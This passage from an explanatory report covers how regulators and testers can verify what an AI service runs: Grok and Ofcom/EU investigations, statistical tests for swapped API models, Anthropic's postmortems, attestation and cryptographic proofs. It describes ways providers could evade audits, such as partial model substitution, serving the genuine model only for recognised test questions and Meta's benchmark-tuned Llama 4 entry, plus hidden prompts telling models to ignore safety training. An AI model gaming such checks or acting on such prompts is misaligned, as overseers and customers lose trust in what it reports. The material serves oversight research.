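A tester could also give the published prompt to the same model through xAI's API and compare the answers with those on X. Differences might come from search results, filters or another version of the model rather than a different prompt. Similar answers would be reassuring only about the subjects the tester tried. People noticed the May change within hours because it affected replies on all kinds of subjects, but a secret instruction about one politician or company could go unnoticed for months.

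Publishing the prompt is also a poor defence against the kind of unapproved change that xAI said had happened. If the GitHub page had already existed in May and staff had updated it by hand, it would have shown the approved prompt while the account was running the altered one. Only someone with access to the production server, or to trustworthy records of what it had loaded, could have seen the mismatch.

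A perfect copy of Grok's system prompt would not have been enough to answer Reuters's question in January, because the change might have been in an image filter or a geoblock.

### What regulators could demand

Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. A week later it began sending X legally binding information requests. Companies must answer these accurately, completely and on time or risk a fine (Ofcom, 2026). This duty is the main difference between Ofcom's requests and an email from a Reuters reporter, which X could lawfully ignore. The Act also allows Ofcom to require a live demonstration of how a service's systems and algorithms work.

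Ofcom also tested the service from outside. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X for February and March 2026, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. This is the same black-box access the reporters had, but it is more useful to Ofcom because Ofcom can compare the results with what X has told it. If X reports that it switched on a filter on a particular day, and Ofcom's accounts still get the images the day after, either the filter is weak or the report is wrong, and Ofcom can demand the records that would show which.

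In evidence gathered for its investigation, Ofcom has already found one fault that outsiders might easily have missed. Some pornography behind X's age gates remained visible to users who had not proved they were adults, but only under specific conditions. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X changed its system immediately when Ofcom raised the matter, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

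According to that case page, last updated on 14 October, Ofcom has set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content because of X's changes to its age gates. It made no finding on those duties and is concentrating on illegal content. It has not yet decided whether X broke the law, and would first have to issue a provisional notice and give X a chance to respond. It aims to publish another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described the October update as disclosing new restrictions on the Grok chatbot, but the only change Ofcom's case page describes is to the age gates.

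Ofcom's powers also cover only part of what Grok does. The Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. An image that a chatbot makes in a private conversation, without searching the web, generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic or users can share it with one another on the service. In February Ofcom therefore said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although it was still demanding answers from xAI and considering a case about age checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, can examine this issue more broadly. It is investigating both X and xAI, including whether they put safeguards in place against harmful images made from people's personal data.

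The European Commission opened its inquiry on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it will check whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying Grok's functions there. The DSA also lets the Commission inspect a company's premises and order access to its databases and algorithms, with explanations of how they work.

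The duty to report in advance is easier to enforce than anything that depends on Grok's behaviour, because the Commission knows whether it received a report. X's annual risk reports are also easy to check. Vergnolle read all three and found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". X might reply that Grok is a separate service from another company, but Vergnolle argues from the legal and technical links between the two that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. The Commission has yet to rule on that, but if it agrees, it could find a breach without establishing how any of Grok's filters were set.

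The Commission's inquiry was still open on 3 December 2026, when it issued preliminary findings in another DSA case, that Meta was in breach over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Those findings came a little over two and a half years after proceedings opened. At the same pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in the second half of 2028. By then nobody will be able to test Grok as it was in January 2026, so the Commission will have to rely on whatever it tested at the time and on the records that X and xAI kept. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, and X was already fined €120 million in December 2025 for breaching the Act's transparency rules, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

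### What the nudification ban adds

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban applies whether or not the system belongs to a social network, so it can cover the standalone Grok app, which lay outside Ofcom's main powers. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, except for smaller companies.

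The ban's second test for providers matters more for Grok than the first, because few providers of general chatbots would admit that their product is meant to make images that undress people. Under the text quoted by Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, the ban also covers a system whose design, training or features make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, if the system lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the images and "correct observed or reported misuse". A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material.

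Outsiders can help to establish that an outcome is reproducible. Reuters did something close to that when nine people repeatedly got sexualised edits from Grok by typing ordinary requests. The pictures might not count under the ban, however, because many showed people in bikinis and the ban concerns "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities". In that respect, X promised more in January than the ban now requires. The Commission's draft guidelines may clarify what the ban covers, and the consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

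A few dozen requests are too few to judge the safeguards. A filter that fails on one request in a thousand would probably have passed Reuters's test, but on a service with millions of users it could let through a great many images. The ban sets no maximum failure rate for a safeguard to count as reliable. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable measures. Both are part of the system's configuration, so a regulator would want to know which safeguards run on each surface and how often they fail, and would have to check again whenever they change.

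Some violations need no such investigation. When a site advertises undressing as its service, its purpose is clear and the law only has to be enforced. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

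For a general chatbot like Grok, the duty to correct misuse may be the hardest to check, because it concerns a sequence of events. A regulator would have to establish when the provider learned of a problem, what it changed in response, which parts of the service it changed, and whether the images then stopped. The regulator can use repeated outside tests to establish only whether the images stopped. For the rest, it needs dated records of complaints and configuration changes. X and xAI provided no such records when Reuters asked what had changed in January.

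## Statistical tests of whether an API serves the model that was evaluated

The reporters who tested Grok had no known version of it to compare with, so a change in its answers could have had many causes. For the many models whose weights are public, a tester can put the same questions to a trusted copy and to a company's API, then use statistics to judge whether both sets of answers came from the same source. For the refund assistant, this would address only whether the model behind it is still the one in the evaluation report.

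### How the served model comes to differ

One reason a provider might not serve the model that was evaluated is to save money. API customers pay for a model by name and get back only text. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could cut costs unnoticed: passing requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights at lower precision (quantization), cutting the model's reasoning time, or reusing its answer to a similar earlier request. Customers who buy through unofficial resellers may be more exposed. According to *AEX* (2026), Zhang and colleagues identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim compatibility with the official ones, and found them in 187 research papers.

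A mismatch can also arise when a developer submits a different model for testing from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with downloadable weights. Its launch announcement reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena then explained that Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and the customised model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The entry's label included the word "Experimental", but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that nothing indicated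 that the results did not apply to the downloadable model. Once LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Providers also make mistakes, and Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of how the service around its models went wrong. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers faults in the software and hardware that run Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to Claude Code and two related products.

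| What changed | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for longer texts | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (full rollout took longer) | 30 | API and cloud platforms |
| A wrong setting put stray characters into answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Anthropic's own API |
| A compiler fault sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 | Anthropic's own API |
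| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Claude Code and related products |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Claude Code and related products |
| A line in the system prompt limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Claude Code and related products |

Each date range ends when the problem was fixed, so Anthropic may have found it somewhat earlier. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, announced the change inside the product, and reversed it after complaints.

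Anthropic was slow to notice some of the faults even though it had full access to its own systems. Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when complaints had become more frequent. The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. In 2026, human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test failed to catch the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. Weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the new line in the prompt, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

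The 2026 changes did not affect the API. Someone who compared the API with a trusted copy of the model would have found nothing wrong between 4 March and 20 April, while people using Claude Code on the same models were getting worse results.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Testers have to compare patterns across many answers from the API and a trusted copy of the model, using a two-sample test. Checking for identical text doesn't work in practice, even with the randomness in the model's word choice turned off, because different chips and serving software round numbers differently, and one changed word alters everything after it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this check in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with 100 questions and two open models, and the answers from API services never exactly matched those from their own copies.

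Suppose a tester asks a model whether a complaint should go to a member of staff, and the only possible answers are A (yes) and B (no). The tester puts the question to the trusted copy and the API 100 times each.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy | 70 | 30 |
| API | 50 | 50 |

If both were the same model, the best estimate of its habits would come from all 200 answers together, which contain 120 As and 80 Bs. Each row should then have about 60 As and 40 Bs. The chi-squared statistic adds up how far the four counts are from these expected values:

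χ² = (70 − 60)²/60 + (30 − 40)²/40 + (50 − 60)²/60 + (50 − 40)²/40 ≈ 8.33

A gap at least this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand if the models were the same (p ≈ 0.004). A permutation test estimates the same probability without a formula, and it works for almost any measure of difference. The tester shuffles the 200 answers, splits them into two groups of 100, and measures the gap between the groups. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the observed one.

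The tester must choose beforehand how small p has to be to raise an alarm. With a threshold of 0.05, an honest provider would set off a false alarm in one test out of 20. That may be acceptable for a single audit, but a regulator who ran the test every hour would get around 440 false alarms a year.

The other kind of error is missing a real change. The chance of catching one is called the test's power, and it falls quickly if a provider swaps the model for only some requests. Suppose the API in the example used the substitute for one request in ten. Its answers would then split about 68 to 32, and the tester could not distinguish that from 70 to 30 with 100 draws. Even with about 4,100 answers from each side, a test at the 0.05 threshold would catch the substitution only about half the time.

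### Comparing whole passages

Most questions have far more than two possible answers. A model asked to continue a paragraph may never write the same text twice, so counting identical answers is of little use. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar the answers are instead. Their measure of similarity, or kernel, lines up two texts and counts the positions where both have the same character or word fragment. The test then combines three averages:

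difference = (similarity within the copy's answers) + (similarity within the API's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

In the A and B example, suppose the similarity of two answers is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the trusted copy splits 70 to 30 and the API splits 50 to 50, two answers from the trusted copy match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), two from the API match 50% of the time, and one from each also match 50% of the time. The difference is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If both sources split 70 to 30, all three averages are 0.58 and the difference is zero. This measure is called the maximum mean discrepancy, and a permutation test can check whether its value is too large to be due to chance.

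In simulations with known changes, such as compressed weights and hidden watermarks in the text, the test had a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then applied it in the summer of 2024 to 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) offering four of Meta's Llama models through nine companies. They accepted Meta's weights as genuine at either full precision or a commonly used lower precision, and flagged the 11 endpoints that differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

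Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. The result also depended on the prompts. Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B passed when asked to continue Wikipedia paragraphs but failed on programming tasks and general instructions, so an auditor who used only the Wikipedia task would have cleared it.

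A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse, because on programming tasks, differences in the text were only moderately related to differences in accuracy. The 11 failures also don't establish that anyone meant to deceive. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect answers, and one of these, Together AI, passed every test despite saying it compressed its models. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider learned of the research before publication.

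### Small and partial changes

The kernel test is much weaker when a provider makes only small changes. Cai and colleagues found that when a provider sent 20% of requests to a compressed version of a large Llama model, the test flagged it no more often than it would flag an honest provider. Text classifiers trained to distinguish compressed from uncompressed models were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

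Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information from each request. For each prompt, they take one answer from the API and 100 from the trusted copy, score each answer by how unlikely the copy was to produce its words, and find where the API's answer ranks among the others. If both are the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so its ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. Ranks that bunch together indicate that the models differ.

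This test was usually more powerful than the kernel test for the same number of API requests, and it reliably detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training. But it could not detect 8-bit compression of two of the three models tried. It avoided one of the kernel test's false alarms, which arose because Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer from a Mistral model, shifting every character by one position. The kernel test flagged the service every time, but mostly stopped doing so when Zhu and colleagues put the space back.

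Honest providers also serve the same model with different settings, such as temperature, penalties for repeating words or a default system prompt, and seldom document them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a three-step test that tolerates these differences.

1. The tester runs each API answer through the trusted copy and measures how surprising its words are, compared with text that the copy would write itself:

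   z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

2. The tester finds the temperature at which the scores average out to zero. Most honest differences in settings make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so this step removes much of their effect.
3. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3. If a provider has swapped the model for a few requests, those answers should stand out individually. The alarm threshold comes from running the trusted copy under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings and recording how many high scores honest service can produce.

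With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 real endpoints that appeared to be honest. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions, the test caught a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model at least 69% of the time. Mei and colleagues also adapted the two earlier tests, setting the thresholds to allow for the same range of honest settings. These adapted versions caught none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on.

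API-TAIL was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one set of conditions, it caught this substitution 69% of the time when one company served the older model, but almost never when the model's developer served it. A regulator would therefore find it harder to use this test to check whether a provider is still running the predecessor of the evaluated version.

### Watching one API over time

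A tester without a trusted copy of the model can still compare an API's current outputs with its earlier ones. *You've Changed* (2025) does this by comparing linguistic features of text collected at different times. More sensitive methods use the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely options for each word fragment, which some APIs return with the text. These values shift slightly whenever the weights change, even if the chosen word stays the same.

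In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send an API the single letter "x", ask for one token in return and record the probabilities. Because these vary slightly between requests, they repeat the request many times and use a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods. In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of further training. Checking an API every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the kernel test.

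The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from the providers, outsiders can't tell how many of the 37 affected users. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but the words attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into fragments.

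Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for short inputs for which two words are almost equally likely to come first in the model's reply. With randomness turned off, the model should always choose the likelier word, but tiny rounding differences make it switch between two that are nearly tied. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time.

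If the two words were equally likely, three answers would all match a quarter of the time even without a change, so the method uses several inputs and looks for shifts that last. Over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for one Mistral model now went to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost around 50 cents a year per endpoint at those endpoints' prices.

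A software firm could easily afford such a monitor for the model behind the refund assistant, and would know to repeat its own tests after an alarm. But the monitor cannot distinguish a new model from a new chip, and it does not show whether the change affects refunds.

### Testing for a system prompt

A regulator that has received the software firm's system prompt may want to know whether the live assistant uses it. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method by Levin and colleagues that checks this with another two-sample test. The tester puts the same questions, several times each, to the live service and to the model with the known prompt. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each source, and measures how similar the two averages are. A permutation test then checks whether the difference is larger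 than chance would explain.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, studied the related problem of how a prompt's owner could recognise a stolen copy. In 288,000 responses from four families of models, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in outputs. Their method would score a service using the owner's prompt higher than one using a different prompt on the same model about 88% of the time. Rewording the stolen prompt did little to hide it, but adding a sentence that asked for a formal tone could hide it. On a task with short, structured answers, that sentence reduced the success rate from 98% to 55%, barely better than chance.

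Sensitivity to style is a problem for a regulator because important changes may hardly affect style. If the software firm raised the automatic refund limit from €50 to €500, the assistant would handle the customer's €35 refund as before, and only requests between the two limits would reveal the change. An instruction to use a more formal tone might make every answer look different without any customer gaining or losing money. The regulator would need questions designed around the rules it cares about. As with Grok's published prompt, a difference in documents, tools or filters could also look like a different prompt.

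### Whose copy, and whose traffic

For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, only the provider has the weights, so outsiders have no trusted copy to test against. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for models sold through APIs, notes that customers can then only look for drift from their own earlier samples. If an evaluator saved a few hundred answers on the day of the evaluation, a regulator could compare them with later answers to the same questions. In the Llama 4 case, saved answers from LMArena would probably have exposed the mismatch as soon as Meta released the weights, because the customised version's answers were so different in style.

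Even a good signature would have done little to detect Anthropic's misrouting fault in its early weeks. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a test of 200 requests will include one or two of them on average, and an honest service might produce more mismatches than that by chance. The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. A regulator testing through its own Google Cloud account would almost certainly have seen nothing, even if the bank's software firm was using Anthropic's API directly and getting degraded answers. The regulator would have to test through the firm's account and route to learn what the bank's customers receive.

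An alarm doesn't show which component of the system caused it. Mei and colleagues audited one endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt. Their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with longer answers, although the provider may well have been serving the right model. When they left repetition penalties out of their list of honest settings, the test also flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits under one set of conditions. Filters that replace some answers with refusals could also trigger alarms when the model is unchanged. A regulator can treat an alarm as grounds for asking the provider what changed, but not as proof that the provider swapped the model.

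A dishonest provider might also recognise test questions and use the genuine model only for those. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by using ordinary-looking questions and asking each only once, though they have not tried their test against a provider that knows how it works. The regulator could go further by sending real customers' questions, with personal details removed, through the software firm's normal traffic. Stronger checks are possible if the provider cooperates. For example, *DiFR* (2025) uses a shared random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, so that a tester can compare an answer with the trusted copy's output fragment by fragment. Secure hardware could provide evidence of which software and weights the provider had loaded, so the tester would not have to infer this from the answers.

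## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof of what is running

Outsiders can use statistical tests to infer what a service is running from its answers. Attestation and cryptographic proof require more cooperation, because the company running the service has to supply evidence about the computation. An attestation is a signed statement from secure hardware about which software and data a machine has loaded. A proof of inference is a mathematical argument that a particular output came from particular weights. Attestation adds little computation to running a model but requires trust in a chip maker. Proof removes the need for that trust but takes far more computation.

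### Measuring what a machine loads

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. Inside the TEE, the machine identifies files by hashing them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A regulator can therefore check 15 GB of weights by comparing two short strings, without seeing the weights.

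If the software firm ran the refund assistant on an open model loaded onto its own server, attestation would work as follows.

1. On the day of the assessment, the assessor records the hashes of the server software, the weights and the system prompt.
2. Months later, the regulator sends the live server a random number.
3. The secure hardware hashes the server software as it starts, and that software hashes the weights and the prompt as it loads them.
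4. The hardware signs all the hashes, together with the random number, using a key that the firm cannot extract from the chip.
5. The regulator checks the signature against the chip maker's published key, checks that the random number is its own (otherwise the firm could resend an old statement), and compares the hashes with the recorded ones.

In the terminology of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, the server is the attester, whoever checks the hashes is the verifier, and whoever acts on the result is the relying party (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026). A regulator could check the hashes itself or rely on someone else's check.

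### One changed word

The assessed prompt says "Refund duplicate fees up to €50; pass other cases to staff". If the software firm changes "duplicate" to "disputed", the assistant may refund any fee that a customer objects to, but a test with the duplicate €35 charge would not reveal this. The edit would flip about half of the 256 bits in the prompt's hash on average, so the regulator would see that the prompt no longer matches the assessment, although the software and weights still do.

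Correcting a spelling mistake would change the hash as much as a major rewrite would, so a mismatch doesn't show how much a change matters. The regulator still has to obtain the new text and decide whether the old assessment covers it.

The firm could give its prompt to the assessor and only the hash to everyone else. But a rival who guessed the wording could hash versions with different refund limits until one matched. The usual remedy, which *IMMACULATE* (2026) sets out, is to join a secret random value r to the message m before hashing:

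c = Hash(m ‖ r)

The result c is called a commitment. The firm can't later claim a different prompt, and nobody without r can test guesses against it.

Attestation covers only what the measured software hashes. If the assistant reads its refund limit from a settings file that the software does not hash, the firm can raise the limit to €500 and every hash will still match. Someone therefore has to read the software and confirm that it hashes everything that affects refunds.

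### From audited models to attested guardrails

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that ties a model's test results to its later use. The model provider sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions, so neither sees the other's files. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log with signed hashes of the weights, code and questions. When the provider serves customers, another TEE loads the weights and shuts down if their hash differs from the logged one. Otherwise, it signs each answer together with the customer's prompt and the audit score.

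The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits, on ordinary processors in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining gap came from not using a GPU. The prototype ran at 1.8 tokens a second, which was too slow for live customer service.

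The audits used their own short system prompts, such as one telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the signed record for each answer doesn't include a system prompt. If the bank's assistant ran this way, the log would show that its weights had received a certain score, but the auditor would have measured that score using its own prompt.

GPUs with their own secure mode have since made attestation much faster. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA H100 attached to a sealed virtual machine on an Intel processor. Hashing took about 27 seconds, nearly all of it for the weights, and signing took about one second. For a single prompt, this tripled the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. For a session of 50 prompts, the total rose by only 13%, from 227 to 256 seconds, because the machine hashed the weights only once.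 The baseline was the same sealed machine without the hashing, so these figures exclude any time added by the sealing.

PAL*M also has a method for large collections of data that a program reads in no fixed order. The machine hashes each record with its position in the collection as it reads it, then multiplies the results:

collection hash = h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × …

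Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so two runs on the same records produce the same hash, while replacing or altering a record changes it. The researchers used this method for training and test data, and it took about 2.5 milliseconds per record. It could also cover the passages in the bank's document index, but the bank occasionally replaces its fee schedule, and someone would have to approve a new hash each time.

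*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends attestation to more of the configuration. The hardware signs a single hash of the system prompt, inputs, model and output, so changing any of them invalidates the signature.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest to the filter around an agent. An open-source guardrail runs inside a Nitro enclave and checks everything that goes into and out of the developer's private agent. In simulated attacks, the attestation check caught all ten attempts to run a guardrail with an altered line of code and all 100 attempts to change a response after the hardware had signed for it. Responses took 34% longer on average, and the server cost $0.192 an hour instead of about one cent, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

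The design deliberately does not measure the agent, including its system prompt, because developers want to keep these secret, so it would not detect the bank's changed word. In the experiments, both the agent's model (GPT-5.1) and one of the guardrails (Llama Guard 3) ran on outside services. The attestation could show that the enclave's code called those services, but not which weights they used. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

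Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports that, in tests of an agent platform called Omega, impostors could trivially pose as MCP tool servers when nothing attested to the servers' identity. Omega runs agents inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) and checks each tool call against a written policy before allowing it.

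*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a simpler check, already built into the agent Enclawed, whose developers wanted to use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers safely. Before the agent connects to a server, its software verifies a signed clearance for that server and limits the agent to a fixed list of the server's tools. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each server also sign a hash of every tool's definition, along with the tool's version and software dependencies, and that the agent's software check these before every call. For the refund assistant, this would reveal a change in the refund tool's published description. But the tool's operator, rather than secure hardware, signs these hashes, so they show only what the operator claims its server runs.

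### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Since 2024, Apple has used attestation in a consumer product, Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and to list the releases in a log that it can add to but not secretly rewrite. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's pledge that users' devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running software on the public list. The servers also must not let Apple's staff widen their own access by loading extra software at runtime, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*.

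The user's device checks the attestation before it sends anything. If a regulator instead checked the bank's assistant once a month, the software firm could keep one attested server for inspections and send customers to another. The bank's own app could prevent this by sending messages only to servers with a valid attestation, which would cover every conversation that went through the app.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in use. Attestation must rely on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

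Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows that attestation can work in a mass-market product, but its guarantees are about privacy. A valid attestation assures users that the server runs published software, which outside researchers can inspect for ways it could leak data. It isn't evidence that the answers are accurate or fair. Apple also decides which software its devices trust, so it approves its own updates, although a public log makes it hard to do so in secret.

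### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a provider show that an output came from particular weights without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment that fixes the weights. It then computes the output and a proof, which anyone with the commitment can check.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum of products. In Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review of the field, one of the main building blocks is the sumcheck protocol, which checks such a sum without adding it up. In a tiny example, the provider claims that g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy adds up to 9 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6.)

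1. The provider adds up the two cases for y and sends what remains, a formula in x: 7x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9, as 1 + 8 does.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 36. The provider sends what g becomes when x is 5, which is 16y + 10. The verifier checks that 10 + 26 = 36.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, where the new formula gives 74, and confirms that g(5, 4) is 74.

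A provider that falsely claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different formula at the first step, such as 8x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false formula will almost certainly give a wrong value. The provider must then prove that wrong value as the total in the next round, and the last check exposes it. Real systems draw the random numbers from an enormous range, which makes it practically impossible to avoid detection by chance. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. The final check needs a value that depends on the weights, and the provider supplies that value along with evidence that it matches the commitment. Zero-knowledge versions add random masks so that the exchange reveals nothing else.

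The provider has to account for every intermediate number in the model this way, so proving the answer takes much more computation than producing it. The table gives reported speeds, mostly from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg (2026) in *Sable*. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve. The set-ups differ too much for an exact ranking.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Hardware |
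|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds (2.6 a second) | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens a minute (1.4 a second) | Ordinary server processors |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (44 a second) | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
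| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 111 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |

Attestable, a start-up, describes its figures as "alpha results", according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. By default, each FlashProve proof covers one new token after a 1,024-token passage, so proving takes roughly nine seconds per checked token.

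In September 2026, before the two November systems appeared, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated this technology as still requiring research and development. None of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and it put the cost orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability. FlashProve has since shown that the method can handle a very large model, but the proofs are still slow and expensive. Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, whereas PAL*M's hashing and signing added 13% to a session. A Sable proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. The bank might reasonably pay that for conversations that end in a complaint, but probably not for every question about a fee.

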